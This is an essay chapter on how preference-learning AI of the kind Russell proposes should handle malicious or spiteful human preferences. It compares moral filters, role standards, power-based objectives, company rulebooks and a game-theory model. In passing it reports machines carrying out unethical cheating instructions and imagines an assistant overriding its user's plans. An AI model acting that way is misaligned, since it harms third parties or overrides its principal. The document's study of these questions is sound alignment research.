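Floors, caps and taxes on flashy cars are additions to Russell's original plan. Each requires someone to decide what to discount and by how much. A designer who wants to avoid those decisions might hope that learning people's preferences and adding them up is enough.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Russell wrote that some people are evil, so a robot needs a way to "filter out" value systems that conflict with the general welfare. But he also asked whether designers could avoid corrupting their robots without deciding in advance which values to allow, since any such decision would reflect a particular culture. Over the years he has offered several reasons to think they could.

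### Learning from sadistic demons

Many people worry that a machine that learns from human behaviour will learn to lie, steal and cheat as people do. A hobbyist science fiction writer raised this worry in *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

Russell's answer is that the machine predicts preferences without adopting them, as with the robot in the vegetarian household. Its observations change its beliefs about people but not its objective. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that such a machine wouldn't behave like the people it watched even if they were "sadistic demons".

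This is a good answer to the fear of imitation, as long as the designer builds the machine that way. Developers of language models start by training them to reproduce text people have written, so imitation remains a concern for those models.

The answer doesn't settle whose wishes the machine serves. Suppose Robbie works for four demons, each with a caring coefficient of −0.5 towards each of the other three. Every demon then has an effective weight of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so Robbie would make all four of them worse off. Robbie would have no malice of its own and would stop if the demons reformed, but an observer would have trouble telling it from a malicious machine.

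One commenter on LessWrong distinguished behaviour from preferences. People mostly lie and steal to get something else they want, and a machine can look for a better way to get it. This approach works for Russell's bribe-taking official but not for a sadist. The commenter concluded that learning human preferences is necessary for a machine to act well but not sufficient.

The retired writer agreed, and complained that Russell gives the impression of having dealt with evil when he hasn't. This is a little unfair to the book, which discusses malice and proposes giving malicious preferences less weight, but the complaint is fair when applied to the three principles, which mention neither malice nor the weighting. The writer also argued that if law and ethics limit what a machine learns from people, then human behaviour is no longer the ultimate source of information, as the third principle requires.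 A filter need not have that effect, because Robbie can learn about Alice's malice from her behaviour and then decline to act on it. This changes the first principle but not the third.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about malice. If most of them would hate to live among machines that torment the unpopular, Robbie will learn this and include it in the sum. The machine would then have learned a moral filter, so the designer wouldn't need to install one.

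Russell suggests something similar in his note about people's differing wishes over inequality, for which he thanks the philosopher Toby Ord. He concludes that his approach has room for many moral theories and doesn't have to treat any of them as correct. He doesn't apply this to malice, though one easily could.

Suppose some people would each give up 0.005 units of well-being to spare Bob a loss of one unit that served only to please his enemies. Their objection has the same effect on the sum as a caring coefficient of 0.005 towards Bob. If each enemy has a coefficient of −0.005, one objector cancels out one enemy. With 600 enemies and 400 objectors, the remaining 200 enemies reduce Bob's weight to zero.

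So the argument fails when the hostile group is the majority, and in a large population that majority can be very slim. Among 100,000 people who feel equally strongly, 50,100 enemies and 49,900 objectors also leave Bob with a weight of zero. The objectors may feel more strongly than the enemies, but nothing guarantees it. The enemies can also have preferences about preferences, such as wanting Robbie to ignore the objectors.

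Another commenter on LessWrong pointed out that we have preferences about our own preferences. Harriet may be ashamed of envying her sister and ask Robbie to ignore her envy. Robbie can do so without a moral filter, since this is what she wants on reflection. That may deal with much ordinary envy, but it doesn't help with a man who hates his neighbours and is proud of it.

A defender of the argument could also point to bills of rights. People have adopted constitutions that forbid majorities to do certain things to minorities, and Robbie can learn from this because adopting a constitution is behaviour. But people who want a bill of rights want some things to stay forbidden even if a large enough crowd would outweigh their opposition to persecution in a sum of preferences. If Robbie learns that people want this, it can fully satisfy them only by having a filter.

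### What if everyone were like that?

In the 2017 paper, Russell tentatively suggests borrowing Immanuel Kant's idea that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. Russell applies it to reward functions, which describe what someone wants. If a reward function gives "negligible or negative value to the well-being of others", he writes, it "lacks self-consistency", because if everyone had it, nobody would obtain much reward. A robot could use this test to reject some values without a list of forbidden ones.

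As worded, the test rules out selfishness as well as malice, since a selfish person gives other people's well-being negligible value. That seems too strict when a machine is dividing things up. In the earlier example with 12 units of food, a selfish Alice and a selfish Bob get 6 units each, and each has a utility of 1.79. If both are malicious, with coefficients of −0.5, they get the same food but half the utility, and at −1 their utility is zero. So between two people the test identifies malice but not envy. If Alice and Bob are equally envious and equally well fed, neither has anything to envy, and each still has a utility of 1.79.

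The test also misses hatred of a particular group. Suppose a despised family makes up 1 percent of a town, and everybody, including the family, wants the family to suffer. If Robbie obliges, 99 percent of the town gets what it wants and loses nothing. Because so many people obtain a large reward, this hatred passes the test, even though the family members are the people who most need protection.

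Some harmless ambitions would fail the moral filter. If everybody wanted above all to win the Olympic marathon, nearly everybody would be disappointed, but that is no reason for the machine to ignore a runner's wish to win.

A defender could repair the test by describing people's values more generally. The runner wants to excel at something, and the town wants to persecute whoever is weak. Then the runner passes and the town probably fails. But I could as easily describe the runner as wanting to beat everyone else, and choosing between these descriptions requires the kind of value judgement that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

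### Hoping that people improve

If living with altruistic machines makes people kinder, as Russell hopes, there will be less malice to filter. He gives no data for this.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes less encouraging evidence from experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), in which people delegated tasks to machines. Participants asked for more dishonesty when they could set a general goal or supply training examples than when they had to spell out each action. Perhaps people find it easier to ask for a good result than to tell a machine to lie. The experiments concerned cheating and can't show how years of living with a kind machine would affect anyone's character. But a designer has to decide how the machine will treat malice when it is first used, before it has had time to improve anyone's character.

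### A machine that can say no

None of these arguments protects Bob from a hostile majority. In January 2017, a researcher who had just attended a conference on beneficial AI argued for a different approach on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. When pressed, people in the field said that "value-aligned" AI meant AI aligned with the user's values, which the researcher thought were just the user's preferences. The post imagines a "BFF app", an assistant designed to be your best friend. The app might cancel all your meetings because it decides you need more free time, or take you somewhere remote instead of to lunch with a new friend because it decides you have enough friends. The results would be far worse if you were a misanthrope and the app learned to get you what you wanted.

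The researcher concluded that an AI needs to understand rights, obligations and permissions to know when to say "no" to bad preferences. Parts of the post confuse learning a user's values with adopting them, which Russell's distinction between the two addresses. The point about rights still holds, because a right isn't just another weight to be balanced against people's preferences. If you send your assistant to the pharmacy, you don't want it to steal the medicine or push to the front of the queue, however badly you need the medicine. Similarly, if Bob has a right not to suffer for other people's amusement, it makes no difference how many people would be amused.

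Somebody still has to decide which rights the machine should respect. The researcher acknowledged this and noted that people who don't believe in objective moral values might accept only an AI designed for a particular community. A reader of the post suggested giving the machine a large collection of past actions that people had judged acceptable or unacceptable, so that it could find the closest match to what it was about to do. This requires less theory, but in a prejudiced town many of the past judgements will also be prejudiced.

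Several later proposals put the moral limit outside the sum of preferences. Two spiteful requests show how they differ. Harriet might ask Robbie to pretend to be Bob and cancel his hotel booking. Or she might ask it to tell the city about Bob's unlicensed extension, which anybody may legally do.

### Standards for the job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training an assistant to meet the standards of its role. It would still learn what Harriet wants, but it would learn separately what good assistance is. They suggest that a good assistant admits what it doesn't know about her, leaves hard choices to her, puts her lasting values ahead of what she asks for in the moment, and respects other people. If she wishes someone harm out of anger, it might try to dissuade her, and if she asks it to harm someone directly, it might refuse.

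They argue that developers already do something close to this but call it learning preferences. The people who rate a language model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would like for themselves.

An assistant of this kind should refuse to cancel Bob's hotel. The extension, in which Harriet wants to send the report, is harder. Robbie could suggest that she sleep on it, and if she were merely angry, that might be enough. If she still wanted to send it the next morning, the standards of the role wouldn't clearly determine what Robbie should do, since decent human assistants would disagree.

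Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate the standards. They give practical reasons for preferring this to adding up everyone's preferences. No developer has an incentive to build a machine equally benevolent towards everybody, and no machine could do all the necessary calculation. People should also find it easier to agree on a few rules than on a scale for comparing all their wishes.

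Whether negotiation would protect Bob depends on what makes an agreement fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two views. On the first, an agreement is fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting point. A hermit has little to bargain with, so his safety would depend almost entirely on that starting point. On the second, which they are more sympathetic to, the rules need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Bob could reasonably reject a rule that let his neighbours' machines torment him, even if nobody else objected.

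They also suggest that some people should have a veto. For example, copyright holders might have the right to block an AI that copied published stories, even if most users would enjoy it. If Bob could veto harm done to him for fun, his veto would in effect be a moral filter. Such a veto would need limits, because otherwise a corrupt minister could veto his own removal from office.

### Counting options instead of wishes

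*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a robot that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals they might have. The robot forms no beliefs about what anybody actually wants.

For every possible goal, the robot estimates the probability that a person could achieve it. It raises each probability to an exponent greater than 1, such as 2, and adds the results to get a total, X. The person's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of X. With an exponent of 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has an X of 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so reliable options count for more than gambles.

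The robot adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to keep the total low. Since 1/X rises steeply as X approaches zero, the robot is most protective of people who have few options left. The full formula has further settings, including one that discourages trading power now for power later.

Suppose Harriet and Bob each have an X of 8 for the week of Bob's holiday. The total is 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. Cancelling Bob's hotel would cut his X to 4. If Harriet wants Bob to be miserable, being able to make him so counts as an option like any other and raises her X to 9. The total becomes 1/9 + 1/4 = 0.36, which is worse, so the robot has reason to refuse. Harriet couldn't change this by having stronger feelings. Even if she gained a million options, the total would stay above 0.25, because Bob's part alone would be 0.25.

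This design is attractive because Robbie doesn't need to know why Harriet wants something. It doesn't have to distinguish malice from envy, and she gains nothing by hiding her motives. Its objective protects Bob much better from malice than from greed. A crowd's pleasure in watching him suffer has no weight, but the crowd could still outweigh him if its members got real options out of his loss. For example, reducing Bob from 8 options to 1 would be worthwhile if it gave 64 other people 9 options each instead of 8.

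Ignoring motives also has disadvantages. The city might make Bob tear down his extension, which would reduce his options and barely increase Harriet's. Robbie would therefore have a reason not to report it, and that reason would be just as strong if Harriet's complaint were honest, unless the extension endangered someone. Also, much spite doesn't reduce anyone's options. If Harriet wanted help writing Bob a cruel anonymous letter, it could make him miserable for weeks without limiting what he could do.

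Heitzig and Potham say only that such an objective might be beneficial and safer than one based directly on utility. They have the robot maximise it "softly", favouring better actions without always taking the best one. This is meant to limit the damage if the objective is wrong, but it also leaves some chance that the robot will take an action that scores poorly on the objective.

### Written rules

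Companies that sell AI assistants have mostly relied on training and written rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts.

Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. One of their examples resembles the problem of spite. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user asks, but should withhold the information if the user says he wants to kill his sister with it. Claude may then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he says he was joking.

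The document also has seven absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints", on actions such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Askell and Carlsmith liken these to filters on the actions that Claude will consider. Harsanyi's filter instead removes preferences from a sum. A filter on actions is easier to apply, since the machine needs to recognise only what it is about to do, not what somebody feels. But none of the seven prohibitions covers a grudge against a neighbour, so Claude has to use its judgement in that case.

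The hotel case should be easy to judge, because Claude would have to deceive the hotel and harm Bob. For less obvious cases, Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Most people who ask how to report an unlicensed extension probably have a fair reason, and a report does limited harm, so Claude should help. If Harriet adds that she only wants to see Bob cry, the knife example suggests that Claude should take this into account. It could reasonably decline, or it could help anyway because the city will decide the case on its merits.

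Harriet can therefore often get help by leaving out her motive. Claude usually can't check what users say about themselves, and Askell and Carlsmith don't want it to assume bad intentions without good reason. A household robot that had watched Harriet for years would be harder to fool. Askell and Carlsmith also hold Claude to a very high standard of honesty, which would rule out satisfying a sadist with a fake film of Bob in agony that she believed was real, though Claude could still write her a story about his agony.

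OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar structure, with root-level rules and defaults that users or developers can override, but the company is more reluctant to have its models judge what people ask for. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern is close to Russell's worry about AI researchers deciding what people should want. It suggests that an OpenAI model should help with the extension unless a specific rule forbids it.

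Rules of this kind work only if training makes the models follow them, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, machines were considerably more likely than human helpers to carry out fully unethical instructions. Those instructions were to cheat, and people's willingness to cheat for someone might not predict their willingness to help with a grudge. Still, the result is a reason to test assistants with spiteful requests before trusting their makers' written rules.

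### Whether people would choose a restricted machine

A moral filter protects nobody if people prefer machines without one. As Ao and Wu note, Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems with strong moral constraints may lose out to systems that can behave well or badly, whichever benefits them. Ao and Wu agree that constrained systems may disappear, but for almost the opposite reason.

In Ao and Wu's model, people meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both cooperate, but each can gain by taking advantage of the other. In their numerical example, a player earns the following amounts.

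| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Some people are selfish and care only about these amounts. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate. For them, mutual cooperation is worth 6, more than the 5 they could get by defecting. But nobody can see which type anyone else is, and a conditional cooperator will cooperate only if the other person is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and earns 1.

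Now each person chooses an AI to act for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each person can see which kind the other has chosen, so choosing the moral AI is a believable promise to cooperate, and other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating. When conditional cooperators make up between a sixth and a half of the population, some of them choose the moral AI, and cooperation appears where there was none before.

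Selfish people always keep the unconstrained AI and cheat everyone who has made the promise. The table shows the outcomes for different shares of conditional cooperators.

| Conditional cooperators | People using the moral AI | Average earnings of the selfish | Average earnings of conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 2.12 | 1.31 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.16 | 0.98 |
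| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When conditional cooperators make up 40 percent of the population, everyone earns more than the 1 unit they would have earned without the moral AI, but the selfish gain most. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The population therefore moves down the table until conditional cooperators, the people who wanted the moral AI, make up only a sixth of it and nobody uses the moral AI any more. Without the moral AI, both types would have earned 1 unit and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent.

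Small changes to the model don't prevent this. If people can see each other's AI only 80 percent of the time, adoption stops when conditional cooperators fall to about 21 percent, because a promise is worth less when others may not notice it. If the moral AI's restriction fails 10 percent of the time, adoption continues until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5 percent, because its users can occasionally cheat too.

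Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI makes more difference. Both types can then end up choosing the moral AI, in which case everybody earns 3, so the selfish have no advantage. But the selfish still do better in some other possible outcomes. Which outcome a society reaches may depend on what people expect of one another.

This is a theoretical result, and the model contains selfish people but no malicious ones. The model's moral AI is also much more restricted than a machine that only refuses to act on malice. It has to cooperate even with someone who is cheating it, whereas Robbie could ignore Alice's malice and still turn down a bad bargain for her or take a cheat to court. Malice, as Russell defines it, does nothing for Alice's own well-being, so a filter that blocks only malice should rarely lower her earnings and would give selfish neighbours no advantage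 over her.

Revenge may be an exception. If thieves know that Alice's machine will never retaliate, they may steal from her more often. Russell thinks a policy of deterrence can serve the same purpose as revenge, and a filter could allow Robbie to punish as a deterrent. People protected in this way would have little reason to avoid a filtered machine.

Malicious people have the most reason to avoid a moral filter, because it would deny them what they want. If filters were optional, they would buy machines without them. Bob could choose the machine with the strictest filter and still be harmed by his neighbours' machines, so a filter meant to protect him has to apply to theirs as well.
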